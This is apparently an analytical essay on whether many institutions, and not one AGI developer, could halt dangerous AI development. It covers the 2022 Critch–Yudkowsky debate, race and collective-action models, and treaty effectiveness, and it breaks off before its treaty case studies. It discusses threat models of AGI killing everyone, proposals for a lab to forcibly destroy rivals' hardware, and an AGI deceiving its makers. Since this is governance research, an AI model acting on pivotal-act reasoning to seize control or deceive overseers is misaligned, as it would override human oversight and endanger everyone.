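# Feasibility of distributed pivotal processes for ending AI risk: the 2022 proposal and the record since 2023

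## What was proposed in 2022 and how to test it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that could do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Some researchers who study its risks expect that many laboratories will eventually be able to build one, and that an AGI could kill everyone if its makers failed to control its goals. On that view, one careful developer is not enough. Even if the first AGI is safe, a later one may not be, so the danger lasts until something stops careless projects everywhere.

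In the spring and summer of 2022, a small group of researchers debated how AGI development could be halted, mostly on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. Some thought a single developer would have to use its own AGI to stop all the others. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, argued that many institutions could each do part of the job, and that even planning for one developer to do it alone was harmful. Both sides relied on forecasts in 2022, but governments and companies have tried many of those parts since 2023, so the forecasts can now be compared with what happened.

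### Acts, outcomes and processes

The idea of a pivotal act comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who used it to mean an act that prevents anyone else from building an AGI that destroys the world. His standard example is an AGI that burns every GPU (the chips used to train and run AI models) on Earth. Yudkowsky does not recommend this. He chose it to show roughly how much power such an act would need, because the acts he knew of were outside what people could respectably propose. Researchers who used the term also did not count a measure that delays AGI by a few years as pivotal unless somebody had a plan for using those years to achieve lasting safety.

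In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Critch defines "pivotal act" a little more loosely, as a single large act that turns humanity off a dangerous path and onto a safer one. He objects to one person, institution or AI system carrying out the change alone, but not to the change itself. He calls the safer state of the world a "pivotal outcome", a term that leaves open how it is reached. A "pivotal process" reaches that outcome through separate acts by several states, companies and other institutions, none of which brings it about alone.

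Critch's example is an "AI immune system". The whole internet, including satellites and connected household devices, becomes far more secure, and a network of non-nuclear electromagnetic pulse emitters, which disable electronics, physically shuts down any equipment that appears to be running rogue AI agents. If one institution imposed this system on the world, that would be a pivotal act. If some companies designed and built the emitters and various states installed them in their own jurisdictions, that would be a pivotal process, though the resulting system would be the same. Critch admitted that the system needed many more details before it could work, but he asked readers to assume it would, because he wanted to discuss how an outcome comes about.

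### The case against the single act

Two months earlier, in April, *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (Critch, 2022) criticized an argument that Critch said he had heard from dozens of people. He accepts its first premise, that AGI could cause human extinction unless its makers align it very carefully with human values. The second premise is that if the first group to build AGI makes it safe but allows other projects to continue, one of those projects will probably build an unsafe AGI that kills everyone. Critch accepts this too, but would change "the group allows" to "the world allows". The argument concludes that the first group should use its AGI to build weapons against other developers' hardware, such as nanotechnology that attacks GPUs or drones that carry small electromagnetic charges. Critch rejects this conclusion and denies that it follows from the premises.

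Together, the premises show that somebody has to stop the unsafe projects. To conclude that the first developer has to do it, the argument also needs the premise that nobody else can or will. Critch thought people had assumed this without examining it.

Critch doubted that an AI company would have to act alone and by force at the last minute. He argued that before a company reaches AGI, it will probably develop other capabilities that surprise people. It can show these to neutral and influential outsiders who had thought them impossible or no cause for concern, and those outsiders will begin to help with regulation long before that last minute. Critch did not want to leave regulation to governments without help from the technology industry, but he rejected the idea that one laboratory must do all the work and make all the judgement calls. The whole proposal depends on such capability demonstrations,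 and it can be tested against several that took place after 2022.

The other half of the April post is about how the plan affects the people who hold it, years before they carry it out. Critch uses "forcibly" to mean methods that violate, or threaten to violate, property or the norms of public communication: hacking into competitors and destroying their data, sending tiny robots to find and wreck their hardware, flooding the media with generated campaigns against them, or demonstrating such powers and bargaining. A laboratory with this aim must hire people who can tolerate an adversarial stance towards the rest of the world. Other institutions will not want to work with it, and its own staff will start to distrust newcomers who doubt the plan. If the team gets a powerful technology, it will feel pressure to use it quickly, before competitors can shut it down or defend themselves.

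Critch also expects rivals to hear of the plan from staff who leave. Rivals would then have reason to fear for their property and even their physical safety, since an attack on their hardware might go wrong and hurt them. They would also face a winner-takes-all contest. Critch expects both pressures to make them more desperate and less careful. He bases these predictions on general knowledge of how organisations behave and offers no case history. By his account, the successful laboratories of the day, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, did not espouse the plan, so there was no example to examine.

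In the April post, Critch agrees that humanity should develop tools for destroying hardware, for emergencies such as an AGI loose on the internet or an irresponsible nation that develops AGI unsafely. But he rejects the idea that AGI developers should be the ones planning to build those tools, partly because an AGI that carries out or even prescribes such an intervention might be deceiving its makers. A pivotal process in his sense may well end with states having coercive tools.

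The June post adds the positive claim that a distributed process is safer than a single act because it can go piece by piece and does not change the whole world at once. Critch also thinks it is easier, although he grants that coordinating many actors takes more effort. He reasons that it avoids repeatedly alarming people about a small group that means to remake the world, and that laboratories do not have to fill their offices with people who think like "villains", a phrase he borrows from the alignment researcher John Wentworth. He writes, "I'm not arguing that we (humanity) are going to succeed", and neither post rules out that a distributed process could be safer and more practical than a single act and still have poor odds.

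Readers of the April post, *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, focused on the missing premise. One commented that "humanity should do X" is not a plan, and that people who talk of pivotal acts commit no fallacy but are just much more pessimistic than Critch about gathering evidence and persuading global institutions. That seems right, because the premise that nobody else will act is a forecast about governments and can't be refuted by logic alone.

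Wentworth illustrated the same doubt with gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. It had produced frightening demonstrations, and regulators had many ideas for restraining it, yet the world had not banned it. Wentworth conceded that the analogy was imperfect, but the differences weaken Critch's case further, because people know what a plague looks like and there is no giant economic incentive to do the virology. Wentworth also complained that the April post lists the drawbacks of aiming at a single act without comparing the two routes' chances of success. The complaint is fair, since the June post does assert that comparison but gives no estimate for either route.

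Another commenter described the two routes as ends of one scale, running from a person whose unlimited technical ability lets them do everything from a basement without politics, to someone with so much political power that they don't need the technology. The commenter argued that any realistic strategy mixes the two, and Critch welcomed the correction, agreeing that the debate had become either-or. The commenter also argued that a shock may change political actors' priorities but doesn't make them any smarter, and that it most helps those who prepared. For example, rapid vaccine approval would have been much easier if someone had met everyone at the US Food and Drug Administration and built vaccine factories before COVID-19 arrived. On this account, a capability demonstration does little unless someone whom officials already know has a worked-out rule ready to propose.

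Another reader questioned the second premise, which both camps share. The reader suggested that people might be able to live safely alongside unsafe projects, without stopping any of them, if the leading AI were safe and helped with defence (vaccines against engineered viruses, for example), deterred attackers and made it easier to strike bargains. The reply was that attack is often easier than defence. The reader accepted this as a default but did not think it settled the matter.

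### Why critics thought many small acts would fall short

Yudkowsky sets out his side of the dispute in the opening points of "AGI Ruin", a long list of reasons for expecting disaster that he posted in June 2022. In point 4, he notes that GPUs are everywhere and that researchers keep improving algorithms and publishing them. He guesses that two years after the leading actor becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well, and the computing power needed will keep falling. If all the powerful actors held back together, he argues, they would delay this but not prevent it, unless hardware and software progress both stopped completely worldwide. By this argument, it would be very hard for a treaty to end the danger, but a treaty would still have some value. One commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* (2026), who defended the point, added that a treaty would help drastically.

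In points 5 to 7, Yudkowsky argues that building only a weak, harmless system solves nothing, because somebody else will build a strong one. A sponge is also perfectly safe, he remarks, but it does not stop a competitor from destroying the world six months later. So while few actors have AGI, one of them must use it to do something large that prevents the rest from ever building a lethal one. He argues that no weak system could do this, because any system powerful enough to stop every other AGI is too powerful for weakness to make it safe. He mocks the idea of releasing a language model on Twitter to improve public reasoning, which he says would be "cool" but would not delay Facebook's AI researchers in destroying the world.

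Critch quotes the passage about weak acts and says he believes it is correct, but he and Yudkowsky draw opposite conclusions from it. Yudkowsky concludes that if only enormous acts suffice, someone must find a way to perform one safely, while Critch concludes that if every sufficient act is that dangerous, no single actor should attempt one. The passage is about what one developer can do with one AGI, so it leaves open whether many acts, each too weak alone, could together be enough. The argument about restraint does bear on that question, and the problem there is any actor who does not take part in the restraint.

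Yudkowsky sharply criticized the immune system proposal in the comments under the June post. He asked who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use on countries that refused to submit. He also asked whether the plan included killing political leaders with drones, and who would control the drones. He wrote that he had talked of burning GPUs in order to be frank that such things are frightening, and that "it's easy for things to sound less scary when they're vague". Critch had asked readers to set the details aside, which answers the questions about hardware but not the one about countries that refuse, because he said he was writing about how the parts of the world come to accept the emitters.

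Other commenters discussed the engineering, and their exchange shows how hard the monitoring would be. One, with a background in secure hardware, doubted that "evidence of a rogue AI" described any behaviour a machine could look for, and asked how it would tell a rogue AI from a criminal hacker or an intelligence agency. Another set out four possibilities for the detector.

- It is imprecise and quick to fire, and shuts down all the computers.
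- It is imprecise and slow to fire, and a rogue AI slips past.
- It is precise and nobody ever updates it, so its makers must have got a very difficult task right once and for all.
- It is precise because its makers keep updating it, and every update gives an attacker another way in.

If the system is in the United States and locates a rogue AI in China or Russia, someone must decide whether to strike inside that country, even though the alarm may be false.

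Rob Bensinger, Yudkowsky's colleague at the institute, welcomed the idea of a pivotal process but did not want people to consider only processes. He gave four reasons. He guessed that something local, discrete and act-like would be necessary, even if it was less extreme than melting GPUs. He thought the problem was already so hard that nobody should narrow the options. He worried that talk of processes would encourage overly elaborate plans, whose added layers and actors make it harder to see which step saves the world and to spot flaws. He also feared design by committee, with delays that ruin a promising project.

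Under the same post, Bensinger also distinguished two meanings of "safer". An action can be less likely to cause a bad outcome, or less likely to be followed by one. The US Food and Drug Administration reduced the harm that faulty tests might cause when it blocked COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, but the lack of tests led to much more harm. Critch's claim that a distributed process is safer is easier to believe in the first sense. In the second sense, its truth depends entirely on whether the process finishes. Bensinger expected an AGI to destroy the world within a few years of the first group learning how to build one. He also expected careful projects to be slower than careless ones, so every extra hurdle for the careful seemed suicidal to him.

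Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, replied that the usual definition of a pivotal act excludes options such as a process that gets a fifth of AI developers each year to take safety seriously, with an 80 percent chance of working. He said it also discourages people from asking which small changes would together shift the equilibrium, the settled pattern of behaviour that no developer has reason to depart from. He compared the problem to making a nuclear power plant safe, which engineers do by intervening at many points and adding layers of defence that keep failures from spreading. A heroic fire crew can prevent a disaster, but most of the plant's safety comes from this engineering.

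*Continuity Assumptions* (Kulveit, 2022) sets out the underlying disagreement, about whether AI progress is sudden or gradual, in a table. In its "Discrete World", a sharp boundary divides weak AI systems from strong ones, and weak acts from pivotal acts. Lessons from one side usually do not hold on the other, and there are no fire alarms. Critch's mechanism would have little effect in such a world, because officials could learn little about lethal systems from the weak ones they could be shown. If capabilities grow gradually, each demonstration gives officials fair warning of what comes next. Bensinger did not accept that his view rested on a general inclination to expect sudden jumps. He thought AGI was an invention that would one day start to work, and that a good outcome was like a lock that only certain keys open. He put the odds that pivotal processes, the route Kulveit favoured, would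 be what saves the future, if anything does, at 2 to 5 percent. Kulveit gave the same odds to deliberately planned pivotal acts, the route Bensinger favoured.

Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who then ran the Alignment Research Center, agreed with much of both sides. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) wrote that "no particular act needs to be pivotal". He argued that safe AI systems can shorten the period of danger by speeding up alignment research, demonstrating the risk convincingly, and taking the opportunities that a dangerous AI would otherwise exploit. He also made the strongest argument against the single-developer approach. A laboratory with enough raw power to restrict computers everywhere could dictate any world order it liked, and states would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. Preferring that route to ordinary policy work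 would require extreme confidence about how governments behave, and he did not think Yudkowsky had justified that confidence.

Yet Christiano was not optimistic about governments. An agreement not to build powerful AI would require a kind of cooperation between states that had often failed even when the stakes were clearer and the temptation to cheat was much smaller. In 2019 he gave humanity a 50% chance of meeting a novel challenge of this size, and COVID-19 led him to lower that estimate. He said success through policy would be historically unusual, but he still considered it more likely than Yudkowsky considered human survival by any means.

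### Six tests

Critics and advocates disagree about the odds, but they ask for much the same things of a process that is supposed to work. Yudkowsky's late and weak developers, and Critch's own phrase "the world allows", both demand that it reach everyone. The country that will not submit to monitoring raises the matters of obligation, checking and punishment. Bensinger's few years set the clock. A delay that ends too soon fails the definition of "pivotal", and elected governments change hands every few years. That gives six tests:

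- Coverage: does the process reach every developer capable of building a dangerous system, including states, latecomers and open-source groups?
- Binding force: must those developers comply even when it costs them something?
- Verification: can outsiders check whether they do?
- Enforcement: does somebody have the power to stop or punish a breach, and the will to use it?
- Speed: do the rules arrive before the capability they are meant to control?
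- Durability: do they survive a change of government and last as long as the danger does?

A process that fails one of these tests may still be worth having. Suppose a law slows several developers by a year but leaves two others alone. It fails Yudkowsky's standard, because those two can still build dangerous AI. It may help a good deal by Christiano's and Kulveit's standards if alignment researchers use the year. It may also do harm if the developers it slows are the careful ones, which was Bensinger's worry. Each institution therefore needs two ratings, one for whether it lowered the risk and one for whether it could end the risk, alone or with others. An institution can do well on the first and poorly on the second, and much of the disagreement between advocates and critics comes from confusing the two.

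### The state of AI governance in mid-2022

When Critch wrote, ChatGPT was some months from release and governments had barely begun to act on AI. The *2023 AI Index Report* (2023), from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI), searched the legislative records of 127 countries and found 37 laws passed in 2022 that contained the words "artificial intelligence", up from one in 2016. Such laws do not necessarily restrain anyone who trains a large model. Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* counts 88 AI-related bills proposed in the US Congress in 2022 and 181 in 2023. The European Union did not settle the terms of its AI Act until 2023. Britain and the United States created the first two safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models, in November 2023, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025).

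In *The longtermist AI governance landscape*, Clarke (2022) guessed that only about 60 researchers worked on AI governance out of concern for AI's very long-term effects. *Components of strategic clarity* (2022) described the field as partly "pre-paradigmatic", with many researchers unaware of what their colleagues were working on and no settled view of which policies to pursue.

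## What models of races and collective action predict

Long before the 2022 dispute, economists had studied a simpler version of its central question. They asked how much a group provides of something that benefits everybody when nobody can make the members contribute. Safety from a rogue AI is a public good of this kind, because people benefit from it whether or not they helped provide it. The usual worry about public goods is free riding, where each member relies on the others to contribute. How serious free riding is depends on how the members' efforts combine.

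### Tasks for one, for all and for many

Economists traditionally assumed that group members' efforts add up. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out two other possibilities. Under the weakest-link rule, the group gets the smallest amount any member provides. If every landowner on a low island builds a stretch of the sea wall, the lowest stretch determines whether the island floods. Under the best-shot rule, the group gets the largest amount any one member provides, and the smaller efforts add nothing. The economist Scott Barrett, in *Why cooperate?*, similarly sorts global public goods into single best efforts, weakest links and aggregate efforts.

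In *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods*, an essay for the magazine Resources, Barrett uses a hypothetical asteroid to illustrate a public good that depends on a single best effort. The asteroid will hit the Earth in 25 years and almost certainly wipe out humanity. No world government can tax people to fund a defence, but one successful mission is enough, and Barrett is confident that somebody would pay for it.

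A pivotal act is also a best-shot task, since one developer's success is enough whatever the others do. Best-shot goods are usually undersupplied because everyone waits for somebody else to act. The greater difficulty, which an asteroid mission doesn't face, is that states would see a pivotal act as a threat, as Christiano pointed out.

Preventing every dangerous AI is a weakest-link task. If a single unaligned AGI would kill everyone, it is not enough for eleven out of twelve developers to be careful. Kulveit's proposal to lower the risk by degrees is closer to aggregate effort, because each developer who becomes more careful removes some of the danger.

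Harrison and Hirshleifer, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, predicted that free riding would be least common in weakest-link tasks and most common in best-shot tasks. The results strongly confirmed this when their subjects moved in turn. In a weakest-link task, the smallest contribution decides the outcome, so a member who shirks loses the good too. This is only limited reassurance about AI, because subjects in a laboratory know what the good is worth to them, whereas a developer who thinks the danger is imaginary will see no loss in going ahead.

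Full compliance with a ban also becomes much less likely as the number of developers grows. Suppose each of n developers complies with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The chance that all comply is 0.9^n, which is 0.53 for six developers and 0.28 for twelve. For a 90 percent chance that all twelve comply, each would have to be about 99 percent reliable. If each has a 99 percent chance of complying in any given year, the chance that all twelve comply for ten years is 30 percent.

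Developers tend to comply together, though, because several may be subject to the same law, answer to the same inspectors or be alarmed by the same accident. If their decisions were perfectly correlated, the chance of full compliance would be 0.9 for any number of developers. But one company's restraint can also make others less likely to comply, because it leaves customers and engineers to those that continue. In the worst case, where breaches overlap as little as possible, the chance of full compliance falls to 0.4 for six developers and zero for twelve. A pivotal process is largely an attempt to create shared pressures to comply. Those pressures also carry a risk, because a government that repeals a law frees every developer under it at once.

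The calculation also treats a single breach as fatal. Suppose instead that a developer who ignores the rules has a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. If all twelve ignore them, the chance of catastrophe is 46 percent. If each has a 90 percent chance of complying, it falls to about 6 percent. That level of compliance usually fails when any single breach is fatal, but here it removes most of the danger. Much of the disagreement over whether partial measures are worthwhile is about how likely one careless project is to kill everyone.

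### When restraint pays

So far each developer's reliability has been an assumption. Game theorists try to explain it by what the developer stands to gain. In the table below, two developers (or two states) each decide whether to restrain themselves or race, without knowing what the other will do. The numbers are what a developer gets, on an arbitrary scale.

| A developer's choice | Rival restrains | Rival races |
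|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 in the assurance game, 5 in the prisoner's dilemma | 2 |

If a side gets 3 by racing while the other restrains, this is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, a trust dilemma or a coordination game. Each side would rather restrain if the other does, but neither wants to restrain alone. Let q be the probability that the rival restrains. Restraint is then worth 4q on average, and racing is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + q. Restraint does at least as well as racing on average when q is at least 2/3.

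If the lone racer's prize rises to 5, racing is worth 2 + 3q, which is more than the 4q from not racing for every possible q. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side races even if it fully trusts the other, and both get 2 when they could have had 4 if neither had raced.

The two-thirds threshold is harder to meet in a larger group. Suppose one racer is enough to remove the benefit of restraint for everyone, and a developer believes that each rival will hold back with probability 0.9. The chance that all rivals hold back is 31 percent among twelve developers and 59 percent among six. Both are below two-thirds, so the developer races in either case. The 0.9 in the compliance calculation would therefore not last, because developers who trusted each other that much would still have reason to break the ban.

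Verification helps in the assurance game by raising q. In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer that learns its rival is restraining itself has found the best moment to cheat, so verification helps only if detected cheating has consequences. If the rival discovers the cheating early enough to catch up, the cheater's payoff falls from 5 to 2, and a one-in-three chance of this is enough to cancel the gain from cheating.

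Penalties work more directly. Suppose inspectors catch 80 percent of breaches and the penalty is 2, so the average penalty per breach is 1.6. The lone racer's payoff then drops from 5 to 3.4, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game. If only a complying rival imposes the penalty, restraint is the better choice once q reaches 0.77. If an outside body punishes everyone who races, the threshold falls to 0.4, and if that body's average penalty exceeds 2, restraint is better whatever the rival does. An enforcer that doesn't depend on the parties' own compliance therefore makes restraint much easier to sustain, but states seldom have one above them.

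Repeated dealings can partly replace an enforcer. Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, analyses a simple arrangement in which everyone restrains until somebody detects a breach, and then everyone races from then on. Restraint holds if (1 − δ)G ≤ δψv for every player, where G is the gain from cheating once, v is what a player loses when restraint collapses, ψ is the chance of detection, and δ is the weight a player gives to the next round. In the prisoner's dilemma above, G is 1 and v is 2. If δ is 0.9, a detection chance of 6 percent is enough. If δ is 0.5, the chance has to be at least 50 percent, and if δ is below one-third, even perfect detection fails. A developer who expects to reach AGI in the current round, and to win everything by it, has little reason to care about the next round, so this kind of deal is weakest when the danger is near.

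### How rivalry wears down caution

In these games developers choose whether to race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model that many later papers start from, in which every team races but chooses how carefully. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and picks a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI, which works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity, so at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

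If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety slightly raises that chance by the size of the cut divided by μ, and winning is worth se more to it than another team's win. But the cut also raises the risk of disaster by its full size in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. These effects balance at s = μ/(en), so the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero once μ reaches en.

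In the model, μ measures how much capability matters relative to risk-taking. With μ = 2 and full enmity, five teams produce a disaster 60 percent of the time. Halving the enmity lowers this to 20 percent, and merging the five teams into two lowers it to zero. When μ is very low, the teams take no precautions.

More surprisingly, information about the teams' capabilities increases the risk of disaster. With two teams, μ = 2 and full enmity, the chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows either capability. It rises to 33 percent if each knows only its own, and to 42 percent if each knows both, because a leader who sees a rival close behind cuts corners to stay ahead. At low enmity, knowing only one's own capability can be riskier than knowing both, but knowing neither is always safest.

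This result complicates Critch's proposal, which depends on companies showing outsiders what their systems can do, because rivals may also be watching. However, the model doesn't include regulators, so it can't be used to weigh what officials would learn from a demonstration against what competitors would. The result also doesn't apply to all verification, since an inspector might confirm that a developer is keeping to a limit without revealing its capabilities.

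Armstrong and colleagues also leave out the choice that matters most to a ban, which is whether to build the AI at all. In their model, no team can stay out of the race and somebody always builds the AI. Because e never exceeds 1, losing the race is at worst as bad as a disaster, so the model excludes teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory. The model shows why fewer and friendlier teams are safer, but it doesn't cover whether they would call off the race, although the paper does mention agreements as a way to escape the race to the bottom.

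*Who's Driving?* (Young, 2025) tries to design a deal that would last. In its model, states and private laboratories decide each round how much to invest, whether to cooperate, and whether to share their results in a common pool that benefits them all. They count their rivals' progress as a loss of security. Young assumes that random audits catch 80 percent of the cheaters they examine.

Young's main theorem gives three conditions for everyone to cooperate and share in every round. First, audits must be affordable. Second, the pool must grow fast enough for sharing to be worthwhile, which Young writes as β > γ + ξ/μ, where β is how fast shared results build the pool, γ is how much sharing speeds up a player's own work, ξ is how much a player minds its rivals' progress, and μ is now what the pool is worth to a player. Third, punishment must be credible, which requires ξ to be at least λα/δ,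 a measure of what a player gains by working privately. Players must therefore mind their rivals' progress enough for punishment to hurt, but not so much that sharing stops being worthwhile. Both can be true only if λα/δ is less than μ(β − γ), so the pool has to be worth a good deal more than private progress, which is a lot to assume for companies that depend on their private lead.

The theorem is also weakly supported. Young's proof sketch relies on a result for games in which players observe each other perfectly, but in the model, audits miss a fifth of the cheats. The 80 percent detection rate applies only to players the auditors pick. If they audit one player in four each round, they catch a cheat 20 percent of the time, and by Dasdan's condition δ would then have to be at least 0.71 in the prisoner's dilemma above. Young concedes that a laboratory could hide a small model from the auditors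 and that rival blocs might form. Core members of the proposed consortium would also share their models' trained parameters, which would give more parties access to dangerous systems.

### Which game describes a race to superintelligence

People who think a race is inevitable usually have a prisoner's dilemma in mind. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue that they are wrong even on their own assumptions. The case for an American race to superintelligence, an AI far beyond people at nearly every intellectual task, assumes that its first owner would gain a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument, and conclude that rival nuclear powers would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. An AI able to defeat a superpower's army could also destroy its makers if they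 lost control of it. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge would hold enough power to end democracy at home.

They conclude that each state would rather restrain itself if it believed the other would, which makes the race a trust dilemma. Their example payoffs, on the reading that fits their text, are 10 each for mutual restraint, 1 each for mutual racing, 2 for racing alone and 0 for restraining alone. Restraint is then the better choice for a state once q, the probability that the other restrains itself, exceeds one-ninth, so even quite poor verification could be enough. But these payoffs are only illustrative, and the threshold is low because the payoff for mutual restraint is set so far above the others.

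Katzke and Futerman also show how a sensible state might race. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, but a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. If it considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, it builds. Their argument against racing also does not apply to anyone who races for commercial reasons, or who expects AI to spread gradually without giving anyone a decisive advantage.

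Dasdan presents AI development as a "structural tragedy", in which individually sensible choices produce an outcome everyone dislikes. If racing is better for each actor whatever the others do, and everyone would still prefer universal restraint, then universal racing is the only equilibrium of a single round. A computer has checked the proof, but the proof does not show that AI development meets those conditions. Dasdan argues that it plausibly does, because the first to arrive may capture the whole market if rivals hold back, and anyone who holds back becomes obsolete if rivals speed up. In the November 2026 version, Dasdan concedes that this is "argued, not derived" and that the problem may be an assurance problem instead. The persistence of the bad outcome is also now a hypothesis rather than a conclusion of the theorem.

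Dasdan scores AI governance at 3,981 on an index of how hard such problems are to solve, and climate change and the nuclear arms race at 1,000 each. This comparison adds little to the argument because Dasdan chose the ratings, and the fourfold gap is an average difference of 0.6 of a step on a scale where each step multiplies the score by ten.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, shows when a race is a prisoner's dilemma and when it is a coordination game. Two countries each choose a baseline or an accelerated pace. The first to reach AGI gets A and the other gets B. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a probability x, below one half, of arriving first. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger. The game is a prisoner's dilemma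 when (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, and a coordination game when it is smaller. With A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.25, for example, the game changes from one to the other at c = 20.

This formula shows a tension in Dasdan's argument. Universal restraint is better for everyone because the danger is shared, but if the danger is great enough, racing alone stops being attractive and the prisoner's dilemma disappears. The pessimistic result therefore holds only if the danger is real but modest compared with the prize.

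*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 LessWrong post, gives the probability of doom at which a country no longer gains by racing while others hold back. The threshold is 10 percent if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. How bad losing is does not affect this threshold, but it does affect how much trust a country needs before it will restrain itself. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026), written for RAND, likewise finds that adding cumulative existential risk to its model could create conditions for cooperation.

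In the model by Abraham and colleagues, mutual acceleration remains an equilibrium however large c becomes, because they assume that one accelerating country creates the full danger and a second adds none by joining. They admit that two racers might be more dangerous than one. The LessWrong post's author notes in the comments that if the loser's AI could also cause doom, pausing might be best even for a country whose rival keeps racing. A country that believed this would have reason to pause without a treaty.

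*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states of different strength and assumes that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. Depending on how bad the states think a catastrophe would be, both pause, both race, or they face an assurance game. In a fourth case, the leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe, and the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. A process that binds only today's leaders could create this situation, which becomes more likely as the cost of reaching a given capability falls and more laggards can afford to try. Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control is growing, and cite open letters and opinion polls. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The polls measure public opinion, which may be far from what a government would act on.

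### What the payoffs leave out

Nobody has measured the payoffs in any of these models. Whether restraint is in a country's interest depends on what its leaders believe about the danger, and Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries hold the same beliefs. If one government takes extinction seriously and the other thinks it is a myth, the first is in an assurance game and the second is in a prisoner's dilemma. No agreement on restraint will then hold unless the second government's beliefs or incentives change.

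Most of the recent models also have two players, each a single decision-maker. But a government has to control its own companies, and it may lose office before a treaty takes effect. Abraham and colleagues assume that countries direct what their firms do, which leaves out much of the work in a pivotal process. A binary choice also leaves out the partial measures that Christiano and Kulveit valued, such as a slower release or a better safety test.

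The models also don't explain how players move from one equilibrium to another. Companies and states are already racing, and in an assurance game mutual racing is as stable as mutual restraint. Each side expects the other to continue, so q starts close to zero, and a developer that restrains itself first gets the worst payoff in the table. Players would also race in a prisoner's dilemma, so the fact that everyone is racing doesn't by itself show whether better assurance would stop them or whether they would race even if they trusted each other completely.

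## What earlier treaties achieved and how long they took

When states want to replace a race with mutual restraint, they usually try to write a treaty. They have concluded more than 250,000 treaties on all subjects, but until 2022 nobody had combined the statistical studies of whether treaties work. Steven Hoffman, a specialist in global health law, then led a review of them for the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). Its main result is also its title, "International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects".

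### The statistical evidence

Hoffman writes on Democracy Without Borders that the review took ten years. The team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties among three or more countries. Hoffman's co-author Mathieu Poirier says in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that only about 82 of the studies gave enough detail for the team to combine their results, and that the analysis covered 53 treaties. The studies measured very different things, from trade flows to child labour, so the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error.

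*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman's summary of the findings for policymakers, reports that trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect overall. Child labour increased in countries that joined the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments sign such treaties for the diplomatic credit and face few consequences when they break them.

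Outside trade and finance, enforcement mechanisms such as financial sanctions or expulsion were the only design choice that seemed to help. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. This fits the prisoner's dilemma, where detection without punishment changes little. The team planned the comparisons by enforcement and by policy area in advance and described them in a published protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*.

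Still, the result on enforcement may overstate what a sanctions clause can do, because states choose whether to accept penalties, and those that accept them may have already meant to comply. The negative results are also weaker evidence of failure than the title suggests. A Z-statistic measures how clearly an effect stands out from chance, not how large it is, and Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that researchers may have studied some treaties too little. When nearly every country joins a treaty, researchers have few non-members to compare with members. The review also leaves out treaties between two countries, including the American and Soviet missile agreements, which are the closest precedent for a deal between the United States and China.

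The review offers some encouragement for a deal among a few states. Poirier told Nautilus that treaties with fewer than about five countries seemed to have more effect than those with hundreds, perhaps because small groups are more like-minded. Treaties negotiated through UN agencies had no measurable effect. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a World Internet Conference report by Chinese and foreign experts, nevertheless proposes a system centred on the United Nations. Such a system would help include more countries, but Poirier and Hoffman suspect that countries in large forums weaken a treaty's text until everyone can agree to it.

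The studies also measured larger effects at signing than at ratification or entry into force. Poirier thinks the negotiations themselves, with their press attention and contact between officials, may change behaviour more than the law does years later. If so, talks about AI could do some good before any treaty takes effect. But an effect that fades after signing is a poor basis for a ban that has to last for decades.

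Many states never ratify treaties they have signed, and so are not bound by them. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a Swedish research centre on nuclear disarmament, examined 128 arms control agreements and found that 33 states had signed the Arms Trade Treaty without ratifying it. The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran avoided ratification because the US Senate might have refused. This made the deal quicker to conclude but easier to abandon, and President Trump withdrew the United States in 2018.

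### Four attempts to control a dangerous technology

The details of particular cases are more useful than averages for understanding why a treaty works. The table applies the six tests to four well-known attempts. It measures speed as the time from the first formal proposal by a government to the date the treaty took effect.

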